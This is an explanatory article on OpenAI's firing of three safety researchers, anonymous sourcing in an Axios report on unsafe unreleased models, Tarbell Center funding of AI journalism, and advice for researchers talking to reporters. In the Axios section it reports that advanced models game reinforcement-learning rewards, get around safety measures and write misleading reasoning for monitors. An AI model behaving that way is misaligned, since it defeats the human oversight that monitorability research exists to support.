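The reports on Jacob Coxon's resignation mention no punishment for the Anthropic staff who agreed with him. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information. It hasn't published its evidence, so their former colleagues have to guess which account is right when they decide how freely to speak.

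### Who the three were

Korbak and Balesni both worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can follow what an AI model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes out. Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic. At OpenAI he helped look for the cause of a drop in monitorability in the company's newest models, the Astra family. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. Both also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the incident from outside.

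Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, where she helped lead the work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). The three also credit her with coining the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees signed it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes Wang as a program manager, so she might not count as a working safety researcher under a strict definition.

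### The two accounts

All three posted reasons for their dismissals on X on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He was told that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He got no details and nothing in writing.

Balesni described a similar conversation. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property. He says he never shared any.

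Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for getting into an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. She does not accept that this was a good reason to dismiss her.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case in a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it. Balesni had been talking to people outside OpenAI about commitments by several companies to keep their models monitorable. They wrote that he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, and that he removed sensitive details from documents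 before sharing them.

OpenAI answered on X the next day that it had parted ways with the three after "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company denying that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not say what anyone had done.

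| Question | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | They believe they kept to their jobs and to the company's norms at the time | They broke clear policies, more than once |
| Was contact with METR the reason? | Korbak says he was told so | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Did OpenAI punish them for raising concerns? | Yes, and the stated reasons were pretexts | No, it does not dismiss people for that |
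| Should outside evaluators keep their access? | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, which could mean that each of them did so several times or that there were several violations in total.

The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general ban on sharing confidential information and still have no settled procedure for a kind of investigation it has never run. Korbak and his colleagues wrote that he "made every effort" to follow the policies as they then stood, which does not rule out a mistake.

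The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to keep its models monitorable, and to tell staff clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations.

### How the story came out

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a summary of the early coverage, says that the Journal's first version named nobody. A later version identified the three, citing anonymous sources. TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt all based their stories on the Journal's.

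That report contained a more serious allegation than OpenAI's public statement, which accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the Journal's sources said the three had shared confidential information with an outside organisation. Readers couldn't tell whether those sources were executives defending the decision or colleagues upset by it. The three say they didn't tell the media about their dismissals and would much rather have stayed out of the news.

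Korbak, Balesni and Wang said nothing publicly for a week, and then spoke only through the letter and their posts. None of them answered NPR's interview requests, and METR declined to comment. NPR therefore based its story on posts, the letter, OpenAI's statements and the memo, whose author it did not name. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate one of the year's biggest AI stories, but all three were now in the national news because they had lost their jobs.

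An interviewer might have asked how the three had been communicating with outsiders, a question that became important later that month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed them after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research and now works at METR.

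The use of disappearing messages helps OpenAI's case a little, because the company can't check messages that have been deleted. But many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and OpenAI had allowed Redwood and METR to examine its internal records on the Hugging Face break-in, so talking to someone at Redwood could have been part of the job. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI suspected that the three had leaked model designs, which they deny. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had reason to be nervous about leaks.

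On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave the company until 13 November to answer.

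### What a dismissal teaches colleagues

OpenAI suddenly dismissed three people who worked on safety, two of whom were in close contact with outside groups. Even if the decision was completely justified, colleagues who haven't seen the evidence may become more careful, because they can't tell a justified dismissal from an unjustified one.

Public statements hardly help employees decide whether the dismissals were justified. A company would say the researchers had broken clear rules whether it had caught them leaking or just wanted an excuse to dismiss them. An employee might at first think the two explanations equally likely, and expect such a statement after 95% of justified dismissals and 90% of unjustified ones. Reading it should then raise their estimate that the dismissals were justified from 50% to only about 51%. The researchers' denials are not much more informative, because people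 who had leaked might deny it too.

Confidentiality rules are supposed to deter people, and if somebody did leak a model design, OpenAI would want to discourage the rest of its staff from doing the same. The damage comes when employees don't know what is forbidden. If a company forbids three of the ten usual kinds of contact with outsiders and nobody knows which three, a cautious employee will avoid all ten.

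OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the evidence to itself. Describing a leaked design could spread it further, and publishing the details of a dismissal could lead to a lawsuit. But it could tell staff which kinds of contact it allows without discussing the three, as they had asked.

Employees are probably also more reluctant to talk to journalists. OpenAI had invited METR in, whereas employees normally need the press office's approval to speak to a reporter. An employee who is now unsure about talking to METR is unlikely to call a reporter. Sources often talk to reporters on Signal with disappearing messages to protect themselves, so the reported phone checks give them another reason to worry. Whistleblower law gives them little protection, since California's SB 53 doesn't cover conversations with reporters or outside evaluators.

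There is much less evidence that any of this happened. The claim that colleagues were afraid to speak comes from the three people dismissed, who had already left and had an obvious interest in making the dismissals look harmful. Wang wrote that they were hearing about rumours inside OpenAI, so at least some people there were apparently still willing to talk to them. A named employee's account of a concern they had decided not to raise would be better evidence, but a frightened employee is the least likely person to give one. METR might know whether OpenAI's staff had become slower to answer its questions, but it wasn't commenting.

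Outsiders could easily miss the effect even if it were large. In their letter to Altman, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the newest models were poorly monitored. The executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast for the models to ship on time. The public learned of those warnings only after the break-in. If employees stop giving such warnings, newspapers will have none to uncover.

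### The Axios report of 24 November

Less than two months after the dismissals, many people spoke to a reporter about safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, but without being named. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

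The article gives two main technical reasons. The first is that more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. This cheating can include getting around safety measures. The second is that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, and some have written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them.

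Mills describes the sources in several ways.

| Description in the article | What the article attributes to them |
|---|---|
| "More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates" | Many employees doubt that the strongest models can be safely released |
| "Sources inside and outside those companies" | There is a debate about whether to release or even train new models |
| "Researchers" and "sources", in the same sentence | The most advanced models hide or falsify their reasoning |
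| "One researcher" | Models smarter than people will be able to trick them |
| "Researchers and employees with direct knowledge" of what releasing the models would mean | Executives may put profits ahead of safety |
| "Multiple frontier AI company employees" | Executives are out of touch with how severe the risks are |

Only one of these people, the "one researcher", is quoted directly. The researcher predicts what will happen if companies keep making models smarter, until they are "actually smarter than us". The headline is about models that already exist, so the quote doesn't directly support it. The Associated Press might not have published the quote, because it has a rule against opinion from unnamed sources.

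The article also quotes a working safety researcher on the record, but identifies him only as "Anthropic's alignment lead", while it names Altman and Dario Amodei. The researcher is Evan Hubinger, and the quote comes from a September post in which he warned that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

Both companies replied through spokespeople. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It also said that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply contradicts the claim that employees are worried, and Anthropic's supports part of it, since the company rejects internal use as a complete solution.

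### What anonymity gives the source and costs the reader

There would probably have been no story without anonymity. Hubinger and his colleagues could post about extinction under their own names in September because they were giving opinions on a public question. Someone who describes how an unreleased model behaved in an internal test discloses confidential information, and could be dismissed for it even if OpenAI had not dismissed the three. So the sources' anonymity in November isn't good evidence that the October dismissals frightened anyone. The article also doesn't say how many of the sources worked at OpenAI.

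Because the sources are unnamed, readers can't judge what they know. An "employee" of a frontier lab might run safety tests or sell subscriptions. A "researcher" might work on making models more capable, or might work at neither company. The sentence about hidden reasoning is especially hard to interpret because it attributes the claim to researchers at the start and to sources at the end. The researchers may have spoken to Axios themselves, or someone else may have relayed what they were saying.

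The number of sources is also less informative than it looks. More than two dozen is a lot for one news story, and makes it very unlikely that a single person with a grudge misled the reporter. But the figure covers the whole article, so perhaps twenty of them thought the models were unsafe to release, or perhaps five did and the others only confirmed that there was a debate. Even if all of them were employees who shared the same fear, they would be a tiny fraction of the staff of two companies with thousands of people, and they chose to talk to a reporter or were chosen by one. They can say that many colleagues agree with them, but readers can't check this as they can check a list of signatures. The July letter, signed by 394 OpenAI employees, is better evidence of how common a view is, though the view in the letter is much milder.

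The sources' motives are even harder to guess. Some may have wanted to warn the public, and others to win an argument with their managers. Anthropic's shares had started trading five days earlier, and a story about secret models far more powerful than anything on sale could raise or lower the price. The article doesn't suggest that any source was thinking about this, but it also doesn't say whether any of them owned shares.

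Axios could have told readers more at little risk to anyone. Describing its sources as, for example, "nine current employees, four of whom work on safety" would have answered several of these questions, and companies of this size are large enough that it wouldn't have identified a particular person.

Readers can check some of the unnamed sources' claims against statements by named people. In their October letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the monitorability of frontier models was getting worse, and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saying publicly that it was "trending in a negative direction". These statements make it much more believable that models are showing less of their reasoning, as the unnamed sources said, but they don't confirm the stronger claim that models write deliberately misleading reasoning.

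Descriptions of unnamed sources also change as other outlets repeat a story. Two days later, the headline of The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* attributed the warning to OpenAI and Anthropic "researchers", although Mills had described most of the sources only as familiar with the debates. The article itself described them more accurately, but it reported Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction as only a "nonzero chance".

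## Efforts to bring researchers into the news

The unnamed people who talked to Axios in November 2026 had found a reporter willing to spend time on their concerns. Few newsrooms have many reporters who know AI well, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays to train more of them. Its aim is better reporting on AI in general, but it could also bring safety researchers into the news, because reporters who have studied the subject know whom to call and can understand their answers.

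### What the Tarbell Center pays for

The Tarbell Center's main programme is a year-long fellowship. According to the Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows spend three months on a remote course in AI and journalism, meet for a week of talks and workshops, and then work as reporters in a newsroom for nine months. They earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows earn up to $135,000. The previous round offered most fellows $60,000 to $80,000, according to *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*.

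The programme had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, which are large numbers for a subject that few journalists cover. Shakeel Hashim, who works for Tarbell, estimated at about that time that only some 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time, and perhaps 100 more part-time. TIME has had four fellows, and others have gone to Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News, the Verge, the Los Angeles Times and the South China Morning Post. The news site Semafor took one in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

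*Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a funding appeal on Manifund, attributes thin coverage partly to small newsrooms. Even technology desks that follow AI closely tend to put model releases and funding deals first and neglect technical research findings. This fits the older counts of AI news, in which much of the coverage came from business desks or was about product launches.

Tarbell also gives grants. In June 2026 it offered $1,000 to $20,000 for individual pieces of reporting (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). In October it announced a fund for whole newsrooms and series, which will distribute at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The first two grants were $250,000 for an NPR reporting team that covers power and influence, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show that the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose make with NPR (Roush, 2026,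 *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*).

*Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) reports that the second episode of *Machine Gods* featured two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. Earlier in October, Korbak, Balesni and Wang had not answered interview requests from NPR's reporters. A long conversation with hosts who know the subject may have appealed to them more than a news story with room for two sentences. But Newton and Roose were well known before they received the grant and might have gotten the interview without it. Their guests had also left OpenAI, so they no longer needed its press office's permission.

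Tarbell also publishes the magazine Transformer, which has quoted many working safety researchers by name, including Jacob Hilton, Adam Gleave, Marius Hobbhahn and Naomi Saphra. But its readers probably know the field better than most people, so a quote there does less to inform the general public than one on the evening news.

### What the fellows write about

The most detailed account of the fellows' work is a critical article in the Washington Examiner, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The conservative outlet reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Its examples include chatbots that could encourage self-harm or eating disorders, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. It also mentions stories about models that mislead users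 while pursuing their own goals.

Only the last of these is directly about alignment. A fellow writing about eating disorders would do better to call a psychiatrist, and one writing about data centres would call an electricity company. The fellow at NBC News wrote about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it, and the obvious sources for that story are the nonprofits and their lawyers. So a newsroom can gain a well-trained AI reporter and still quote hardly any safety researchers.

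The Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network*, a similar programme for experienced journalists, has supported 35 fellows in 29 countries over four rounds. It also runs courses for reporters and editors who don't specialise in technology. Its fellows have investigated how governments use AI in social welfare and how gig workers unknowingly train AI systems used for repression. Here too, few of the people who could explain these subjects work on alignment or interpretability.

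### The dispute over who pays

Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, according to Manifund's database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of the money. The foundation manages the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and is a major funder of the effective altruism movement. Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety, gave 8%. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave $150,000, less than 1%.

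That last donation caused trouble in 2025, because the institute was one of the nonprofits in NBC's story about OpenAI's legal threats. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that an organisation the institute helped to fund was paying the reporter's salary, and NBC added a disclosure to the article. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI objected to the story's funding but not to its reporting.

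NBC should have published the disclosure with the story, since readers would reasonably want to know that a group in the article had helped pay its author. But the complaint gave no reason to think the article was wrong.

Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from what fellows write, and that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. Bloomberg, NBC and the Verge's parent company treat the fellows as reporters under their own editors, according to people familiar with the arrangements. Recipients of the new grants make all their own editorial decisions. Coefficient Giving says it has no involvement in coverage, and Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says much the same about the magazine's funders.

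The firewall deals with interference in particular stories, but donors can also change what appears in the news through their funding, without seeing a draft. The critics' broader objection is that donors worried about AI are paying for more coverage of it than newsrooms would choose to produce on their own. Tarbell selects the fellows, designs their three-month course and publishes a list of subjects it wants to fund. The Washington Examiner points out that NBC announced major layoffs a month after taking on a fellow whose salary it did not have to pay.

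However, the Examiner's review is weak evidence that the money slanted the coverage. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same desks, who also write about deepfakes, cheating and energy use. It concedes that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives any reporter a reason to write them. Tani found that fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, including some positive about AI and others critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, Tani thought editors should hesitate to take reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view while trust in the media is at a record low.

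Companies pay for journalism as well. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes OpenAI's support for the American Journalism Project, which helps local newsrooms build products with AI. The support began in 2023 with $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for OpenAI's technology. This raises the question of whether a newsroom that depends on a company's tools will report on that company harshly, and a disclosure to readers would be equally reasonable here.

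Tarbell has kept growing despite the dispute. Tani (2026) described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement" when reporting the new fund in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. In November, NPR's public editor, who examines the network's journalism on behalf of its audience, wrote a column about the *Machine Gods* arrangement, *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (McBride, 2026).

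The funding puts safety researchers at risk of guilt by association. If a Tarbell fellow quotes someone at a safety nonprofit that Coefficient Giving also supports, a company that dislikes the story can point out that the same foundation paid both the reporter and the source. Readers may then discount an accurate quote. Some links are closer. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, whom Transformer has quoted, gave Tarbell $10,000. That is less than 0.04% of what Tarbell has received and very unlikely to have bought him anything, but critics could easily use it.

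### Help for the researchers

Media training usually consists of practice interviews. A trainer plays the reporter, records the answers and shows the researcher which sentence a newspaper would probably print. Within an hour, a researcher explaining the blackmail experiment could notice that the selected sentences always include the 96% figure without mentioning that the alternatives to blackmail were closed off.

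Reporters told the Reuters Institute that they return to old sources mainly because finding new ones takes time, which a list of experts saves. The list is useful only if the people on it can answer. If it has 50 safety researchers, 20 of them at frontier labs, and press offices let one in five of those 20 speak on the same day, a reporter on deadline can reach at most 34 people and will waste calls on the other 16. It would help if the list showed which researchers need permission to speak and what each has worked on, so that a question about interpretability doesn't go to someone who tests models for hacking ability.

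Briefings before publication help reporters meet deadlines. Scientific journals often send papers to reporters a few days early under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. Reporters can then read the paper and call its authors, who know which days to keep free. Much AI safety research appears on preprint servers or company blogs instead, often with no warning. A nonprofit could easily brief reporters the day before, but at a frontier lab the press office would decide which reporters to invite and which authors they could question.

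Britain's Science Media Centre, founded in 2002, prepares researchers across the sciences for dealing with the news, keeps a database of experts, and holds briefings where reporters can ask about new work. In the United States, SciLine, a service of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, connects reporters with scientists. Safety researchers at universities fit easily into such schemes because they can generally speak for themselves. An organisation with enough staff can also connect reporters with its own experts, as the AI Now Institute does by offering a different specialist for each subject.

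Another approach is to have people other than researchers explain the dangers of AI. The Frame Fellowship is an eight-week programme for people who make videos about those dangers for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. Its founder, Akshyae Singh, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that ordinary people grasp the dangers easily when someone explains them well. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on the subject, wants an "army of surrogates who are regular people" to speak to their own communities.

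Popular communicators can reach people who would never read an interview with an alignment researcher, but they can also harm the field. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the words. The commentator Anton Leicht, who opposes building a mass movement around AI safety, thinks that expert credibility is among the field's strongest assets and that a badly run campaign could ruin it. If he is right, campaigners are a poor substitute for researchers when a story depends on evidence.

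Some researchers accept that the field has neglected the public. When 17 prominent AI safety experts were surveyed about the field's biggest mistakes two years before the Transformer article, they complained mainly of overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Singh says people in the field tend not to try something without concrete proof that it will work. This makes it harder to start a training scheme or an expert list, because the proof could only come from running one.

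### Advice for a researcher facing an interview

A journalist who covers AI has argued on LessWrong that safety researchers should talk to reporters much more, because otherwise AI companies' publicists and people who dismiss the risks will supply the quotes. A single remark can also change an article. The journalist's example is a CNN story about a suicide involving ChatGPT, in which an unnamed former OpenAI employee connected the case to the wider problem of AI safety. A reporter might not have noticed the connection, or might not have had the authority to assert it.

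Katja Grace, who is used to talking to reporters, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. The journalist wants researchers to steer coverage, whereas Grace goes into interviews without much of an agenda, listens to the questions and says what comes to mind, even if that leads to an unflattering detail. A New Yorker article called Grace an "oversharer", which Grace considered accurate. Grace suspects that reporters may treat people better when they don't feel managed.

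Both approaches are safer if the researcher agrees terms before saying anything of substance, by asking "Are we on the record, and how will you describe me?" Some people around Grace recommend staying off the record as far as possible, but that usually defeats the purpose if the researcher wants their explanation in print. A reader of the journalist's post suggested that sources make their own recording and get permission to publish it, so that both sides are on the record. Some newsrooms would refuse to let a source publish an interview, at least until their own story is out. Even an unpublished recording would be useful in a dispute about a quote.

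The most useful preparation is one accurate sentence that still makes sense if the reporter prints nothing else. A researcher who worked on METR's programmer study, for example, might prepare this: "In our study, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they thought the tools had sped them up." Readers learn from this who took part and that the finding comes from one study. Repeating the sentence near the end of the call would be sensible, since the reporter may have been typing the first time. Grace's relaxed style is less suited to this. It probably works better for a long magazine profile than for a 600-word news story, where a researcher who talks freely for half an hour can't control which 20 words the reporter uses.

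Researchers often worry most about being misquoted. The journalist thinks this is rarer than they expect, and that errors tend to be in the parts of an article that get the least scrutiny, such as a hurried paragraph on how a language model works. Another LessWrong user objected that even if only one statement in ten was wrong, it might be the most important one. The journalist replied that reporters are more careful with the central claims because they worry about being caught in an error. This is plausible for a claim that a company will dispute, but less reassuring for a technical condition that the reporter never realised was important.

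A researcher can reduce the danger by offering to check technical facts. Newsrooms that won't show sources an article, for fear that the sources will soften their quotes, may still agree to a narrower request, such as "Could you read me the sentence that explains the test, or send me the numbers?" Asking for an experienced reporter who covers AI regularly can also help, as the journalist recommends, but a researcher can't choose who calls.

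The two writers' examples also raise the question of when researchers should decline to answer. Grace has answered reporters' questions on subjects as different as expert surveys and dating, and the journalist wants safety researchers to contribute to stories about many kinds of harm from AI. But a researcher who studies deception in models has no special knowledge of suicide and should decline to guess about it. A reporter might ask the METR author whether AI will put programmers out of work. A good answer would be that the study timed tasks and didn't cover employment, followed by the name of a labour economist. A reporter who gets a useful referral has a reason to call back, and the economist may become one of the few people the newsroom quotes.

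The journalist also advises AI company employees who might become whistleblowers to get to know a reporter early, through low-stakes conversations. This would make a later call less frightening. Researchers at frontier labs would still need permission to speak to a reporter, so they could practise with an approved interview about a published paper.

### What each effort can fix

| Effort | Obstacle it reduces | Obstacle it leaves |
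|---|---|---|
| Placing trained reporters in newsrooms | Reporters don't know the field or can't judge a paper | Researchers who may not answer |
| Funding podcasts and long articles | Too little space for conditions and doubts | Companies choose which employees appear |
| Media training | Short quotes that mislead | A refused or unanswered request for permission |
| Lists of experts | Reporters return to the same names | Anyone on the list who needs approval |
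| Briefings before a paper appears | Deadlines of a few hours | Research that a company doesn't publish |
| Advice from people used to interviews | Fear of reporters | Confidentiality duties and the risk of dismissal |

None of these efforts gives researchers at frontier labs the right to talk to reporters. Only a change in company rules or the law can do that, and neither Tarbell nor a media trainer can make such a change. These efforts can most help university researchers and staff at small nonprofits, who are already allowed to talk to reporters but seldom hear from them.

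### Counting who is quoted

These programmes mostly publish figures about their size. The Pulitzer Center counts fellows and countries, and Tarbell lists newsrooms and the stories it has supported. In a 2025 guide for donors, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Tarbell had sponsored at least one person who went on to do good work, but he wasn't sure the field needed more investment of this kind. The Washington Examiner reviewed the fellows' topics rather than their sources. None of this shows whether newsrooms quote more safety researchers after a fellow arrives.

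The simplest way to test whether a placement leads a newsroom to quote working safety researchers more often is to count how many of its AI stories quote one in the year before the placement and in the year of the placement. Suppose the number rises from 10 in 200 stories to 20 in 200. A difference at least this large in either direction would turn up by chance about 6% of the time even if nothing had changed, so a convincing study would need several newsrooms.

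Measuring the effect of Tarbell's fellowships would also require comparison with newsrooms that had no fellow. The 2026 placements began in September, the month Coxon resigned, so quotes from safety researchers would probably rise sharply that autumn at any host newsroom, whether or not its fellow contributed. Comparing fellows with colleagues who cover AI on the same desk would partly solve this, since both had the same news to report. But Tarbell chooses people already interested in AI, who might have called more safety researchers even without its training.

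The clearest way to test whether an expert list changes whom reporters quote would be to assign it at random, as researchers did with caveats in health press releases. A randomly chosen half of a group of reporters would get the list this year, and the other half would get it next year. Comparing whom the two halves quoted in the first year would show whether the list had made a difference. The test would cost very little compared with a $10 million grants programme.
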